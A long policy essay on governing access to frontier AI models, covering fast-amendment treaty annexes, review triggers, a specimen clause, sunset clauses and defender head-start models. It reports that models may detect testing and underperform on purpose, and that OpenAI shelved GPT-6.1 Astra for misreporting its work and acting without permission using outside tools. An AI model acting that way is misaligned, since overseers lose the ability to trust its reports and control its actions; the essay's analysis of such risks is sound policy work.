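Much of the delay in these procedures is meant to give shipowners time to refit vessels, factories time to switch chemicals and parliaments time to pass laws. Access to a model on a company's servers can change much faster, as the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. If governments already had the necessary powers, they could drop the 180-day wait altogether.

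The chemical convention's other deadlines, 90 days for a recommendation and 90 for objections, would still span more than three releases. To finish within one 49-day gap, members would have to cut each stage to about three weeks. METR needs one to two weeks for a typical evaluation, so three weeks for testing and a recommendation is tight but possible. Three weeks for objections is riskier because a small government without AI specialists might miss the notice, and the others would take its silence for consent. The chemical convention partly addresses this by requiring states to acknowledge a recommendation within 10 days. An AI agreement could shorten that to two or three days.

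Tacit acceptance is still the feature most worth copying, and SOLAS has the better version for this purpose. Under the chemical rules, one objector can force a conference decision. Russia gained eight months that way, enough time for about five frontier releases. Under SOLAS, more than a third of members have to object. I would not copy the SOLAS tonnage rule.

The same rule for AI, weighted by each country's share of frontier models, would give the United States a near-veto, since American companies built all the models at issue in 2026. The Montreal Protocol's double majority is a better example to follow. An AI agreement could require support from most of the countries that develop frontier models and most of those that only use them.

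The SOLAS penalty for opting out would also carry over to an AI agreement. Suppose the members adopt a stricter security standard for trusted partners and one government objects. That government could remain a member, but the others would no longer have to accept its vetting of hospitals, banks or software firms. This would give it a reason to adopt the standard later, without the others having to expel it.

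Combining a general duty with a list would help with models that nobody foresaw. Trusted partners could promise not to use any model for attacks, while an annex set out which models need testing and a partner-only period before wider release. The promise would apply to a new model from its first day, even if the annex did not yet cover it. The duty suits users better than developers, because a user knows what an exploit is for and the developer of a general-purpose model often can't tell.

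Drafters would need to decide what members may change through the annex. The ozone negotiators made it easy to tighten limits on listed chemicals but hard to add new ones. Executive Order 14409 has a similar weakness, because a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside its cyber threshold. But in the chemical convention, every change to the schedules can go through the fast procedure. An AI annex should also let members add new kinds of dangerous capability and adjust thresholds and test methods. It should not let them change who decides, or take away an excluded organisation's right to reasons and an appeal.

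Legal force is the hardest feature to copy, because an annex that can be amended quickly is legally binding only as part of a treaty. The 1974 SOLAS convention took more than five years to enter into force. Governments could adopt the same amendment procedure in a political agreement much sooner, but the resulting changes would be no more legally binding than a Wassenaar list.

### Does a fast annex need agreement first?

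A sceptic could answer that these procedures worked because the members already agreed on what they wanted and how to measure it. Governments wanted to protect the ozone layer and could count tonnes of each chemical, and they all wanted to keep ships from sinking. With AI, some governments want to restrict dangerous models while others mainly want access to them, and there is no accepted unit of danger. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes a related point about benchmarks, which can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

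The problem of measurement is less serious than it looks, because to apply a threshold, members need to know only whether a new model is at least as capable as one they already restrict. The same essay accepts that benchmarks put models in roughly the right order, so members could compare each new model with a reference model on a set of cyber tests. The ozone negotiators didn't have to settle their measurements for good either, because Article 2(9) lets the parties use the same fast procedure to revise both the limits and the figures for how much damage each chemical does.

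Disagreement about the goal is harder to overcome. Members of the chemical weapons treaty agreed to update its list while accusing one another of breaking the treaty, and Kelle calls that agreement a "temporary island of cooperation". But they had all accepted the ban on chemical weapons long before. Official OPCW documents also generally avoided the word "novichok", so Russia could accept the new entries without admitting anything about Salisbury. Governments have no comparable ban or shared purpose for AI access.

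A smaller group might agree on something narrower, such as giving defenders a few weeks' head start on each new model. The US government and the three companies already worked roughly that way in 2026, and allied governments might join them in return for access. An annex that can be amended quickly could keep such an agreement up to date. But the agreement would not bind developers in countries outside the group, such as Chinese makers of open-weight models, so the head start could last only until one of them released a comparable model.

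## What should trigger a review of the restrictions?

In 2026, a review of access restrictions usually began because a company was about to launch a model or an official had become worried about one. Drafters who want more predictable triggers can tie reviews to a date, the amount of computing used in training, a measured capability, or a comparison with other models. Companies and governments have tried all four, though mostly to decide which safety duties a developer has rather than who may use its models.

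### Dates

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, took effect in September 2023 and required new tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on the policy's web page that it finished one round three days late. The delay produced better tests, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It now publishes risk reports on its deployed models every three to six months, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026).

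A review scheduled for a fixed date begins without anyone having to prove that something has changed, so a party that likes the existing terms can't delay it by disputing the evidence. The drawback is that new models come out between reviews. With a new frontier release every 49 days, there will be about two in a three-month interval and three or four in a six-month interval. Fixed dates are therefore most useful as a backstop. Anthropic uses them that way to some extent, since its policy also provides for updates between scheduled reports when a particular model changes the risks.

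### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, but it can argue that the model is less dangerous than its training compute would indicate. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

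The Commission can update the number through a delegated act, without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology has to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Commission has no yearly date for reviewing its threshold.

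California's department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it. Compute works well here because a company plans its computing budget months before anyone can test the finished model, which also gives officials time to prepare.

Compute is a poor measure of danger. As training methods improve, later developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay under a compute threshold. Altering a finished model also adds little to its total compute. The extra training that turned GPT-5.4 into GPT-5.4-Cyber probably took a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet OpenAI restricted that version. Crossing a compute threshold is therefore a good reason to schedule a test, but not to restrict access to the model.

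### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on what the finished model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger protections. A developer reaches one of them when AI doubles the pace of AI research, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did in 2018–2024.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or can find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development too. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and tests for a lower alert threshold, which a model should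 cross before it reaches a critical level.

No test directly measures the real-world effects that these definitions describe, so someone has to judge whether a score amounts to "doubling the pace of progress". Readers of Anthropic's policy noticed that the phrase could refer either to AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers, and in April 2026 the company clarified that it meant capabilities. The clarification came in one of four versions of the policy that Anthropic put into effect between 24 February and 26 May. No government has revised a control list nearly that fast, but Anthropic writes its own policy, whereas governments do not let exporters write control lists.

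Anthropic's research threshold also shows how much judgement such a trigger can involve. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast gives everyone more time to prepare, which is the purpose of a review trigger, but outsiders can't check a forecast by running a test.

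The outside tester METR had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. They had agreed beforehand that METR could disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. A trigger for access needs the same kind of agreement, made before the results are known.

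### Thresholds that move with other models

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control on advanced chips and on the weights of the most powerful closed models. It set a threshold of 10^26 training operations but exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model. If a developer anywhere released a stronger open-weight model, the closed models it surpassed would automatically become exempt. The reasoning was that requiring a licence for one model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

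Nobody found out how well this would work, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The exemption also left open how to tell whether one model is weaker than another. A closed model could trail the best open one in general ability and still write better exploits, so for access restrictions the comparison would have to use cyber tests, or tests of whatever danger had prompted the restriction.

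With that change, the idea works well for AI access. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, withholding the closed model from a hospital outside the partner group protects nobody and leaves the hospital worse defended. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, so such a review would usually come due within half a year of a model's release.

A relative threshold, which compares a new model with an earlier one, can also trigger a review. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a new model had crossed its research threshold, and the judgements involved were "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Deciding whether a model is more capable than Opus 4.5 is much easier than deciding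 whether it could transform AI research.

A rival's release is a good reason to review a restriction, but the parties should still be able to keep it. If they simply follow competitors, the least careful one ends up setting the standard. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, the company must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. An access agreement should be no more permissive than that.

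### How a capability test can miss

Several of these triggers rely on tests, which are becoming less informative for frontier models. One problem is saturation, where models solve so much of a test that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, the estimate could not have established whether the model had passed a trigger set at 16 hours.

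In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best-known measure of AI progress had reached its limit on the model that began the year's access restrictions. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure with tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). New tasks solve the problem only temporarily, and they are expensive because METR prefers to time skilled people doing them.

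Some important abilities are hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks call for judgement, and developers have found it easier to train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Cyber skill is easier to score because a computer can check whether an exploit broke into the test machine. A review trigger based on cyber tests is therefore more reliable than one based on the ability to do AI research, though a test on a practice machine doesn't account for real targets' defences.

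Equal increases in even a well-measured score may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people thirty minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a clause called for a review "whenever the horizon doubles", the improvement that triggered it would sometimes be small and sometimes large.

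A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. It could act more carefully than usual or, more worryingly, perform below its real ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models might have stronger hidden abilities. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary work and by examining a model's internal activity, but they can't yet rule it out.

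Testers can also underestimate a model for a more ordinary reason, which is that they don't use the techniques that bring out its best performance. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best, although it thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. After release, however, thousands of users look for better techniques and build new tools around the model, including software that lets it run code, check the results and try again. This makes the system more capable without changing the model's weights, so a score from launch day can be out of date within months.

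Outside testers have less time to prevent such errors. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The paper distinguishes three levels of access. Testers at the lowest level can only send requests and read the answers. Testers at the middle level get some view of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it, which the paper suggests for releases that bring a significant jump in capability. Testers at the highest level have full access to the model's internals and can retrain it. More access lets testers find abilities that ordinary requests would miss, but with some risk of leaking trade secrets. For a restricted cyber model, testers also need a version that doesn't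 refuse, because otherwise they are measuring the safeguards and the ability together.

The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts this with the EU's public criteria. Developers can't plan for a threshold they haven't seen, and if officials misclassify a model, outsiders can't show the mistake. Officials need to hide only the test questions to stop developers from training models to score just below the threshold. They could publish the kinds of task, the reference model, the margin of error and the result.

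### When OpenAI's own tests stopped a release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished frontier model, because of internal test results. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, described two ways in which it was worse. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

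A capability trigger would probably also have led to a review of GPT-6.1, because the model was stronger. But the review might have gone wrong if it had considered only who should have access. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a problem even for a trusted partner. Vetting a bank, for example, doesn't stop the model from misreporting its work to the bank's engineers. A review therefore needs to cover both the model's dangerous skills and how its behaviour compares with its predecessor's.

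Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI less than one might expect. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month, so it had new products to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after the cancellation, about the usual gap between frontier releases. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back an unreliable assistant, since its customers would have suffered. When a model's main danger is that criminals will use it against strangers, the developer bears much less of the harm and has a weaker reason to stop. The case is good evidence that internal tests can halt a launch, but it doesn't show that they would do so when the interests of the company and the public diverge.

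### Reviewing developers, or models nobody has released

All of this assumes that a review covers a particular model before release. In a letter to President Trump on 11 May, three weeks before the executive order, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that the government should select developers for review rather than models. Its president, Brad Carson, wrote that a system's abilities depend on the model, its computing power and the software around it, so any definition based on the model alone may soon be obsolete. The group suggested covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Counting affiliated companies together would stop a developer from splitting itself up to stay below these thresholds.

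These figures would go out of date more slowly than a test score, and a company knows its own accounts. They would also exempt small firms, which is a benefit as long as dangerous models remain expensive to develop. But a small company that cheaply retrained a powerful open-weight model would be exempt too. A developer's size also doesn't show which of its models should be restricted. Carson's letter still called for testing before release, in cyber and in weapons-related fields such as biology. It would be sensible to use a spending threshold to identify the companies that must report their models, and then use test results to choose which models the parties review.

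The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* raises a different objection, that the strongest models are ones the public hasn't heard of. The think tank estimated that in early 2026 the models companies used only internally were about two months ahead of the best public models. The executive order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it may not cover a model that a company plans to use only internally. Lutnick's June letter covered only two named models, so a foreign employee of Anthropic barred from both might still have been free to use a better successor.

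Such successors existed by August at the latest. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic had built two and that its staff were making heavy use of the more capable one. If companies use a new capability internally for the estimated two months before public launch, and open-weight models trail public ones by four months, the capability becomes free to download roughly six months after its first internal use. A review that waits for the public launch loses a third of that time. These figures are only averages and come from different groups, but the loss is large enough to matter.

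The institute proposed that companies disclose any model, at any stage of development, that equals or beats the best other model available inside the company on the government's classified tests. Because this threshold is relative, it keeps up with progress without anyone revising it. But a developer saves many versions of a model during training, each of which may be slightly better than the last, and fully evaluating every one would swamp the testers. The institute's option of a monthly report on the strongest internal models would be easier to manage. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had already begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could see a new model before any formal trigger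 applied to it, though they would need permission to report what they found.

Allied governments have begun to discuss the same question. Interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) met in Sydney on 25–26 August 2026. According to the communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2026), they discussed "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny", but they did not list any or promise to do so. They did commit to deeper work with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models" for cyber security. A common set of tests would be a modest next step, since each government could still draw its own conclusions from the results.

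### A specimen trigger clause

A workable clause can use a comparison with a known model to catch new capability, and a date to catch whatever the comparison misses. It should treat an unclear result as a reason for review, because an unnecessary review takes three weeks, while a missed one could put a dangerous model on sale. It must also require someone to do the testing. METR has limited capacity and skips some major models, so an agreement can't rely on a volunteer. The clause below names CAISI, the US government's testing centre, with the UK AI Security Institute as its substitute. "Reference model" means the strongest model that the parties have already reviewed.

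> A review begins when the agreed cyber tests cannot rule out that a developer's model is more capable than the reference model, whether the developer plans to release the model or uses it only internally. A review also begins if new tools or a newly found weakness in the safeguards raise an existing model to that level, if an open-weight model matches a restricted one, or if three months have passed since the last review. The developer notifies CAISI within two days of learning that any of these conditions applies to its model. If CAISI cannot start within three days, the UK AI Security Institute takes its place. The developer gives the tester a version of the model without refusals, the tools its own staff use with the model, and its test results. The tester also compares the model's honesty and respect for instructions with those of its predecessor. It reports within 14 days of the notice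 and publishes the types of test, the result and the margin of error, but not the test questions. The parties decide on access within seven days of the report and give written reasons. Until they decide, only the developer's staff and the tester may use a new model, and trusted partners keep the model they already have. If the model is already in use, current users keep their access but the developer admits no new ones. If the parties miss the deadline, the terms for the reference model apply to the new one.

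## How long should a restriction last before it lapses?

If a review ends without agreement, the old restriction may continue. A sunset clause prevents this by ending a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. None of the American restrictions of 2026 had one, but the Chinese developer Z.ai did set a date for its own restriction. On 14 August it warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

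Whether two weeks is long enough depends on what the delay is for. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* says defender-first access is meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers. That advantage lasts only while defenders are still fixing flaws the model can find and attackers have no equally good model.

### When will attackers have an equivalent?

Defenders can't control when an open-weight equivalent appears. In May, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on average in general ability. For cyber skills alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for models released in spring 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

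| Tester and type of test | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open models since January 2026 | Closed frontier | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
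| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The testers disagree about whether open models are further behind in cyber or in general ability. Part of the spread in their estimates comes from task length. AISI's short tasks each test one skill, whereas its main simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

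Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

An average lag is a poor guide to how long a lead will last after an unusually large jump like Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its results do not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. At a lag of six to seven months, an open equivalent would have been due in October or November 2026, but a gap that wide could well take longer to close.

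Closed rival models arrive sooner than open ones. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks within weeks, although its ExploitBench score was 40.7. A closed rival is a weaker reason to end a restriction than an open one, because the developer of a closed model can still filter requests and close accounts.

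### How fast do defenders fix what the model finds?

Companies that repair their own code, like Mozilla, have done fairly well, and even a weaker model can help them. Companies fixing their own code used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers.

Mosk offers the most systematic evidence on the partners. The study covers October 2025 to September 2026 and compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. The Glasswing firms' published vulnerabilities rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or some 36 more per firm each month. They rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China, but that comparison stops in May, before most of the growth.

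The extra findings did not slow the repairs that Mosk could observe. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But these measures cover only flaws that have been both fixed and disclosed. Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but the rise in disclosures is about 470 a month across all the firms. Some of the rest may still be unfixed.

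Mosk also found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell mainly because the firms published many more flaws that nobody was attacking. This suggests that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but it does not prove that the head start prevented attacks.

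Open-source software is in much worse shape, because volunteers maintain much of it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, not counting those still unpatched. On 2 November Anthropic's dashboard of its reports (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 disclosed flaws in 680 projects, of which 629, or about 12%, were known to be patched.

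The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), finding only 217 in Anthropic's separate public ledger, out of 37,966 findings. The ledger probably misses many fixes. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that it listed 202 when the dashboard showed 421, and that Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk.

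Not every finding needs an urgent repair, either. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Even so, the backlog is clearly growing. The ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings between September and November, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 in total.

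A patch can also show attackers where the flaw is before users install it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without help. Attackers don't need a restricted model for this. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

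A restriction that lasts until defenders have cleared the backlog could therefore last indefinitely. A longer head start helps only if somebody uses the extra months for repairs, and open-source projects have too few people to make them. Paying maintainers would probably protect more users than keeping the model from everyone else for another quarter.

### Two models of the head start

To work out how long exclusive access should last, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender over each flaw, in rounds of one week. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install. Each week, each side has some chance of completing a step, and a better AI model raises that chance.

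With Mythos Preview, either side has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw in a week, and the attacker then has a 26% chance of writing an exploit. The average time for both steps is

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks.

If both sides get the same model at once, the defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, and the attacker wins. If the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, the attacker's average time rises to nearly twelve weeks, and the defender usually ships first. Landolt and colleagues find that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, while improving both sides' models mostly produces more attacks.

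Their best window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks if the two sides compete over one flaw and 24 weeks if they compete over two. These figures are rough, because a panel of five simulated experts, all run on an OpenAI model, estimated the weekly chances, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves. The figures also depend on attackers staying a full generation behind until the window closes. A 24-week window would close before attackers caught up if they lag by six to seven months, but not if they lag by four.

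*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), adds legal liability. In the paper, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. The policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for. The results hold when the bank's software has few flaws to begin with.

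Liability gives the bank a reason to use the exclusive window to repair flaws, but full liability is not always best. An attacker who expects quick repairs hurries to find a flaw first, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. The attacker can't respond this way during the window, so a longer window justifies equal or higher liability.

Costs determine whether the best policy in Gans's model is to withhold the AI model, release it in stages or release it at once. The choice depends largely on how valuable wide access is. The more valuable it is, the stronger the case for a short restriction, and if the value is high enough, there is no reason to wait. Withholding makes sense when the public would gain little and the danger would remain high after any reasonable head start. Staged access suits cases where the bank can remove much of the danger in a limited time.

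Gans also finds that when search improves equally for both sides, staged access becomes the best policy in more cases, but the exclusive window need not get longer. Faster search makes a head start more valuable, because an unprepared bank would face a faster attacker. It also lets the bank finish preparing sooner.

That result depends on the bank being able to repair what it finds. Mozilla or a large bank is more likely to manage this than a volunteer with hundreds of unread reports. Where repair is the bottleneck, better search mostly lengthens the backlog, and defenders may need more time after all.

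### A worked example

Suppose that a restriction prevents 100 units of harm a month when it starts. As defenders make repairs there is less harm left to prevent, and the figure halves every two months. Meanwhile, people without access lose 20 units of useful work a month. After *t* months the restriction prevents harm at a monthly rate of

100 × 2^(−t/2).

The restriction should end when this rate has fallen to 20, which happens when 2^(t/2) = 5, or *t* = 2 log₂ 5 ≈ 4.6 months. If an open-weight equivalent arrives at month 4, the restriction no longer prevents anything and should end then.

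| Restriction ends after | Harm prevented | Use lost | Net benefit | Net benefit if an open equivalent arrives at month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85 | 20 | 65 | 65 |
| 3 months | 187 | 60 | 127 | 127 |
| 4 months | 216 | 80 | 136 | 136 |
| 4.6 months | 231 | 93 | 138 | 124 |
| 6 months | 252 | 120 | 132 | 96 |
| 12 months | 284 | 240 | 44 | −24 |

If no open equivalent appears, a restriction that ends at three or six months gives more than 90% of the best possible result. But one that runs for a year loses two-thirds of the benefit, and it does more harm than good if an open equivalent arrives at month 4. Drafters can therefore choose a round number without much analysis, provided the restriction does end.

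The speed of repair matters more. If the harm prevented halves every four months instead of every two, the best end date moves to 9.3 months. If open-source maintainers patched as slowly as they did in 2026, it would be later still, and in practice the arrival of an open equivalent would determine when the restriction ends. The same is true of biological dangers, because nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in two months, so the need for protection may hardly fall while the restriction lasts.

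The example also shows how better search can shorten the window. Suppose a new model doubles the initial harm to 200 units a month but lets defenders work twice as fast, so that this rate halves every month. The restriction should then end after 3.3 months, even though its net benefit rises from 138 units to 193. If the initial harm doubles but repairs don't speed up, the restriction should end after 6.6 months.

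### Who has to win the vote?

An end date also changes the bargaining, because it determines what happens if nobody agrees on anything new. A restriction with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters win renewal, so its opponents can often get their way by refusing to agree. Supporters have that advantage when there is no end date, because the restriction then stays in force until opponents win repeal.

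Lutnick's June letter had no end date, so Anthropic lost sales every day while Commerce could wait for concessions. If the letter had expired after ten days, Commerce would have needed to justify a second one, and Anthropic could have offered less. The expiry date would have been good if the danger was as minor as Anthropic believed, but it would also have let the company wait out the letter if the danger was serious.

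In the example, a party with a veto can demand a concession with or without a sunset clause. At month 3, the restriction still prevents 35 units of harm a month at a cost of 20, so it is worth renewing, but a party that can block renewal can demand something for its consent. By month 8, the restriction prevents only about 6 units a month. Without a sunset clause, a party that can block repeal can then demand a concession for ending a rule that should already have ended.

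The voting rule matters as much as the expiry date. If every entry on the Wassenaar export control list expired unless all members renewed it, Russia could have dismantled much of the list since 2022. Governments that share an AI restriction should let a majority renew it. The default can also favour the restriction, as with snapback sanctions, which return unless members agree to keep them lifted.

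### Do end dates force a real review?

Since 2012, the US Commerce Department has been able to place a newly sensitive item in a temporary export classification, the 0Y521 series, and require a licence before allies have agreed to do the same. The classification lapses after one year unless Commerce extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. If it lapses, the item falls into a general category that seldom needs a licence. Commerce may grant two one-year extensions if the United States has proposed a matching control to the relevant multilateral regime. Any extension beyond three years requires the Under Secretary in charge of export controls to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy.

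In January 2020 Commerce used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. It renewed the entry in January 2021 and January 2022. The pandemic had kept Wassenaar's plenary from meeting, which helps explain why no permanent shared control had replaced the entry, so the renewals are poor evidence that anyone had found the software still dangerous. The condition for renewal was still useful because it made the government propose the control to other countries instead of relying on a unilateral control alone.

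Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(c), an agency head may reconsider a control that no multilateral regime has adopted within three years of the United States proposing it. The control continues if nobody makes a decision, so the provision doesn't work as a sunset clause. The three years also never start if the United States doesn't propose the control to a regime. An official who wants to keep the restriction can therefore do so by not acting at either stage.

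Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 with an end date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2012 renewal changed little. By 2024, members had much more to debate, including Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks and published court opinions describing improper FBI searches. A proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212-212 tie, and Congress renewed the law for two years instead of the previous six.

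Both renewals had a deadline, but members knew enough to challenge the agencies in detail only in 2024. That is a bad sign for the White House's AI framework, which remains secret. If only officials know how a restriction has worked, outsiders will find it hard to oppose its renewal with more than suspicion.

Sometimes an end date does stop a programme. The National Security Agency used section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed the section several times, but it lapsed on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. The section lapsed again in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal, though investigators could still use the old power in cases that had begun before the lapse.

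A useful law can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data about cyber threats. It expired on 30 September 2025, just before a budget dispute shut down the federal government. Congress revived it on 12 November in a spending bill, but only until 30 January 2026. Neither the lapse nor the short extension was based on a finding about whether the law worked.

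This record suggests that an end date reliably forces a decision, but often not a careful one. Renewal becomes routine when it takes only a notice, or when it is part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Very short renewals can also become a habit. Before both the 2018 and 2024 renewals of section 702, Congress gave itself a few more weeks or months because it had not finished.

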